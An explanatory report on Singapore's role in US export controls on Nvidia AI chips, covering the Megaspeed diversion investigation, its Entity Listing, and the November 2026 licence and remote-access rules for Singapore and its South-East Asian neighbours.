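Singapore's first big case began with an anonymous tip. Police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and on February 27, 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud. They allege that one falsely told a supplier in 2023 that its servers were for a Singapore company, and that the other two conspired to mislead another supplier about where its servers would go. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

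According to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*, K. Shanmugam, then the law and home affairs minister, said the American companies Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He said the servers might have contained Nvidia chips, and that officials did not know whether they had stayed in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware linked the case to the Chinese developer DeepSeek in its headline, but the authorities had not established that link.

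The charges are for lying to suppliers, which is an offence under Singapore law whatever the goods are. A dealer whose supplier knew the real destination would probably not have committed this offence, even if the sale broke American rules. A fraud law is therefore only a partial substitute for a law that controls the chips themselves, though Shanmugam said that Singapore's laws were good enough and that the problem was enforcement.

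### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres around South-East Asia. According to company records cited in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*, its assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024, and its liabilities grew by almost as much. American officials suspect that it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it complies with US export controls, and has hired an American law firm to review its chips.

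The two governments investigated separately:

| Date | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | Opens an investigation into possible export violations |
| February 2025 | Begins investigating Megaspeed and other companies over possible false declarations | |
| May–June 2025 | Learns of the American interest when US officials inspect Megaspeed on June 24 | Asks Nvidia for sales records; Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed |
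| From September 2025 | Repeatedly asks for help in getting information from Supermicro | |
| February 2026 | Finds insufficient evidence to charge a former chief executive over the declarations | |
| November 2026 | Continues to investigate the company and six other people | Puts Megaspeed on the Entity List |

The American dates come from Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), and most of the Singaporean ones come from a ministry statement reported in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). The police gave the former chief executive a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning to Singapore. None of the other six people has been in the country since the investigation began.

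According to the ministry, companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. To find out whether the servers then went elsewhere, police needed records from Malaysia and from American suppliers, but Supermicro gave only "limited cooperation" and Washington little help. This is the ministry's own account, given while Singapore was under criticism. Still, it points to a real weakness, which is that Singapore holds the paperwork for these sales but most of the evidence of where the servers went is in other countries.

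Some of that evidence may be in Indonesia. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, reports that Indonesian officials raided the company's subsidiary there after the FBI asked for help tracing Megaspeed's chips. The officials found unused server racks without GPUs, which suggests that nobody installed the chips there but doesn't show where they went.

Ang also reports an allegation that Megaspeed channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries. Such totals are hard to interpret because they can include both chips sent to China and chips rented to Chinese companies elsewhere. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal, but keeping them in Malaysia and renting them to a Chinese company was allowed until November 2026, on the usual reading of the American rules.

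On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Apex lent Megaspeed money in 2024 through Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, which pledged its whole business as security. Alibaba says the listing is a mistake because Apex never diverted restricted chips.

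McGuire, a former White House official who favours tighter controls, thinks the listing will have almost no effect because the department left out "Footnote 4", which would have extended it to foreign-made goods, and most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. However, Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers the most advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that officials will now reject licence applications for Megaspeed by default. The gap therefore mainly affects weaker chips.

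According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the department had not added any company to the list since October 2025 and had held off listing DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. When reporters asked Trump about the delay in listing Megaspeed, he said the commerce secretary might have been avoiding a "blowup with China". If so, US relations with China affected how quickly Washington acted against a company in Singapore.

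### Licences for five countries

Since November 19, 2026, the new US rule has required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Commerce Department says these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, except for deals that involve only approved companies.

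A sale needs no such licence if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, destination, chip type, processing power and quantity. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out these terms. Amazon or Google can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singapore company has to apply for one.

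The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a two-tier environment for data centres. BIS decides each application individually, so an operator that waits months for an answer could lose customers to an American competitor even if BIS eventually approves every chip. The exception for American companies makes sense for enforcement, because BIS can punish them more easily than foreign ones, but it also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage.

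### A worldwide limit on renting to Chinese companies

The rule also covers remote access. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore already needed a licence to buy advanced AI chips. BIS introduced that requirement in 2023 and confirmed on May 31, 2026, that it applied wherever the subsidiary was, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the subsidiary could rent the same chips from someone else. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from using remote access in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

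The limit depends on total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or roughly 16,000. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) reports that the January 2026 rule allowing H200 sales to China covers chips with a TPP below 21,000. The estimate is consistent with that limit, since the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100.

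A data centre needs a licence if it gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

For Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips, or fewer than five 72-chip racks.

A company can run AI models for many customers on 750 H100s, but that is far too few to train a leading model. Estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 750 H100s about two years at 40 per cent of their top speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Chinese company Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in South-East Asia. That is more than 130 times the limit, even if every chip is an H100. Because Oracle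 has its headquarters in America, it would not need the country licence, but the limit on remote access would still apply.

Lawyers have identified several details that make the limit hard to avoid:

- **Linked data centres count as one.** An operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's chips among sites that share their work.
- **Indirect customers count.** The limit also applies if a company that isn't Chinese trains a model for a Chinese one.
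- **A change of use can trigger it.** An operator that bought chips lawfully for local customers needs permission before it gives Chinese companies more than the limit.
- **Sellers must ask.** An exporter has to get information about a data centre's checks on its customers, and if the operator will not provide it, BIS can presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, if the company files a report. A customer can also still rent 300 Blackwell chips from each of several unconnected providers. The Chinese developer Moonshot has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwells in Europe. Replacing one of those clusters this way would take about 27 providers, and Moonshot could not easily use the chips together to train one model.

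Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date. In its explanation of the rule, BIS also claims that some of this business was already illegal, because an older control covered chips bought for a data centre if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of its computing power. BIS advises companies that read the old rule more narrowly to report themselves. If courts accepted BIS's reading, some rentals that South-East Asian operators thought were lawful would count as violations.

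The table shows the position in Singapore for a large purchase or rental.

| Who wants the computing power | Buying chips for use in Singapore | Renting chips there |
|---|---|---|
| American company | No licence, but monthly reports | No new limit |
| Singapore company | Licence needed | No new limit, unless it is working for a Chinese company |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence needed since 2023 | Provider needs a licence once it exceeds 12 million TPP |

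### What Singapore will enforce

Singapore doesn't enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally. It expects companies operating there to take those controls into account, and it acts against those that break Singapore law or use the country to get around other countries' rules. The day after the US announcement, Wong promised "clear and firm" action against such companies. After Megaspeed's listing, he said Singapore was investigating only whether the company had broken Singapore's laws, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

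This policy lets Singapore tell Beijing that it applies its own laws and tell Washington that it does not tolerate evasion. However, when a sale breaks American law but not Singapore's, officials can express disapproval but have little legal basis for stopping the shipment.

Wong has tried to make up for this by offering access. He said Singapore could help American officials check how companies there use advanced chips, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025. He thought the country could manage the loss of transshipment business and was more worried about the chips that Singapore companies use. He also said the government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore deploy their chips, but that covers only the roughly 1 per cent of chips that stay there, and the disputed servers went to Malaysia.

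On November 17 Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for continued access to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). In an interview the same day, Teo said she was encouraged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still setting up activities in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*.

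Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said on December 1 that trustworthy companies will keep their access and that Washington wants Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. He added that location tracking would not be enough because officials need to know who can use a chip "from the other side of the world".

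But BIS, not Helberg's department, issues the licences. BIS says it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country works with it on enforcement. Singapore can expect credit for the inspections, but the criteria also favour countries that adopt American controls as their own, which Singapore has so far declined to do. The United States used a similar incentive in its 2024 rule on chipmaking tools, which exempts countries that apply equivalent controls.

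### How Singapore depends on both sides

China has been Singapore's largest trading partner in goods since 2013, while the United States is its largest foreign investor. For chips, Singapore depends more on the United States than on China. Micron, Applied Materials and KLA run some of the most valuable factories in Singapore, and nearly all the advanced AI chips in its data centres are American designs. China could reduce Singapore's trade, but the United States could cut off the technology that Singapore's data centres and most advanced factories use.

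That dependence has not protected Singapore from American tariffs. In April 2025 the Trump administration put a 10 per cent tariff on most goods from Singapore, although the two countries have had a free-trade agreement since 2004 and the United States sells Singapore more goods than it buys. In January 2026 Trump ordered a separate 25 per cent duty on foreign-made AI chips, such as the H200, that pass through the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Singapore makes no such chips, so the duty hardly affects its factories. A tariff on all chips would affect them, and Trump had threatened one by May 2025, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board (2025).

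In December 2025 Singapore was also among the first countries to sign the non-binding declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Eleven months later, the Commerce Department still put Singapore on its list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

China's demands on Singapore are less specific. Beijing usually wants smaller countries not to join American efforts to contain it. In April 2025 its Commerce Ministry warned that it would retaliate against any country that made a trade deal with the United States at China's expense. Beijing has also put pressure on Singapore directly. In November 2016 customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from training in Taiwan, and Beijing told Singapore to respect China's position on Taiwan. Hong Kong returned the vehicles two months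 later. Over Megaspeed, China has instead criticised Washington, accusing it of inventing spy stories as a pretext for a technology blockade.

Chinese pressure may now fall more heavily on companies than on the government. If a Singapore data-centre operator ended a Chinese customer's contract to comply with the November rule, the customer might sue it in China, as Hikvision's subsidiary successfully sued a Singapore shipping company. An operator with no assets in China could ignore a judgment against it, but one with a Chinese business would have more to lose.

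### Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore's neighbours host more of the data centres the rule was meant to cover. The table compares the four governments' responses in November 2026.

| Country | Government's response | Link to the suspected diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Offers US checks and seeks "trusted access" | Home of Megaspeed |
| Malaysia | Checking with customs whether imported chips have left the country again, and whether legally | Destination of the servers that Singapore is investigating |
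| Thailand | Says it was prepared and will examine companies more closely, especially data centres | Site where the White House says Moonshot used Blackwell chips |
| Indonesia | Reviewing the rule and asking industry how it will affect investment | Site of the empty server racks |

Malaysia has gone furthest in controlling chip exports under its own law. Since July 2025 it has required a permit, with 30 days' notice, for anyone who exports or transships advanced AI chips of American origin. This gives Malaysian officials grounds to stop a shipment without a permit even if nobody has lied to a supplier. But the system depends on exporters declaring their goods, so it catches careless traders more easily than smugglers. In October 2025 Malaysia also signed a trade agreement with the United States in which it committed to follow some American economic security measures. China expressed "grave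 concerns" about the agreement the next month.

Malaysia also has more to lose from the limit on Chinese customers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a critique of the cancelled 2025 licensing plan, projected that Malaysia would become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. Chinese technology groups have been the biggest customers of data centres in South-East Asia. If a Malaysian operator had 10,000 H100s and rented half of them to Chinese companies, then without a licence it would have to cut those rentals to 750 chips and find other customers for 4,250. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US".

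Before the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51 per cent of their services in new contracts must go to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied this. The operator in the example would have been within a percentage point of meeting that quota, so the government's limit is much stricter than Nvidia's.

Thailand's government sounded the most willing to accept the new rule. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a hub for sending American goods to China. Indonesia emphasised investment more, although its officials had already raided Megaspeed's subsidiary. These differences are based mostly on what ministers said within days of the announcement, and they may shrink once companies begin applying for licences.

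CSIS warned that the restrictions in the 2025 plan could push the region towards Chinese technology, and The Straits Times raises the same risk for the new rule. This seems unlikely to happen quickly, because Chinese companies have few AI chips to spare for Malaysia or Indonesia. Tom's Hardware puts Chinese demand in 2026 at far more than 5 million chips and supply from Chinese companies at up to 3.5 million, including about a million made abroad. In the next few years, operators in the region are more likely to lose business to American cloud companies, which need no country licence. The risk of a shift to Chinese technology would grow if Huawei could make far more chips than its home market needs.

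### Can Singapore be a "Switzerland of chips"?

Bruno Sergi, an economist who teaches at Harvard's extension school, and Kevin Chen, an investment officer, propose a more ambitious role for Singapore in The Business Times' *How Singapore can become the 'Switzerland of chips'*. They argue that Switzerland became indispensable by connecting finance, trade and rival political blocs, and that Singapore could do the same for chips. It would invest in packaging, AI infrastructure and skilled people, and become a trusted place to store the region's data and train models on them. It would stay neutral, host talks on AI governance, and build data centres with its neighbours because it is short of land.

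Switzerland's own history suggests that neutrality offers limited protection from American pressure. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS paid the United States $780 million and handed over the names of American clients, despite Switzerland's bank secrecy laws. UBS could not do without its American business. A Singapore data centre that runs on Nvidia chips is in a similar position.

The proposal does not discuss American export law, yet that law decides much of what Singapore could offer to both sides:

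| Activity in Singapore | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|
| A local company installs Nvidia's best chips | BIS, by refusing a licence |
| A data centre rents thousands of GPUs to a Chinese company | BIS, by refusing a licence |
| An American toolmaker sells a machine to an advanced Chinese fab | BIS, in most cases |
| A foundry makes car chips for an unlisted Chinese customer | Usually nobody |
| Officials host talks between American and Chinese researchers | Nobody, unless one side refuses to attend |

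Switching to Chinese chips would not solve the problem. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break American rules, because the chips' makers had probably used American technology. A Singapore operator that filled a data centre with Ascends to avoid the November licences would risk losing its American suppliers.

Singapore's importance to the supply chain gives it only limited protection. Sergi and Chen want it to be too important for anyone to cut out, but toolmakers can move production within a year or two, and its one-fifth share of equipment output would not stop Washington from refusing it chips. Even the Netherlands, home to ASML's monopoly, has struggled to keep control of its own export licences.

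Singapore can still be neutral in several useful ways. It can apply its own laws equally to American and Chinese companies and refuse to punish a company only because another government has blacklisted it. It can keep selling mature chips to both sides. It can also bring people from both countries together, as it did in 2025 when it hosted a conference where researchers from American and Chinese institutions agreed on priorities for AI safety research. None of this needs permission from BIS, although a major expansion of AI computing in Singapore would.

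The hardest choice for Singapore is whether to write its own controls on AI chips. A permit requirement like Malaysia's would let officials stop a suspicious shipment without proving that someone had lied to a supplier, and it would probably help Singapore companies get American licences. Singapore could present the requirement as a neutral rule for all exporters, but if the list of controlled chips copied the American one, Beijing would have reason to see it as American policy. Without such a law, Singapore must rely on inspections and fraud cases to convince the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which could still decide that they aren't enough.
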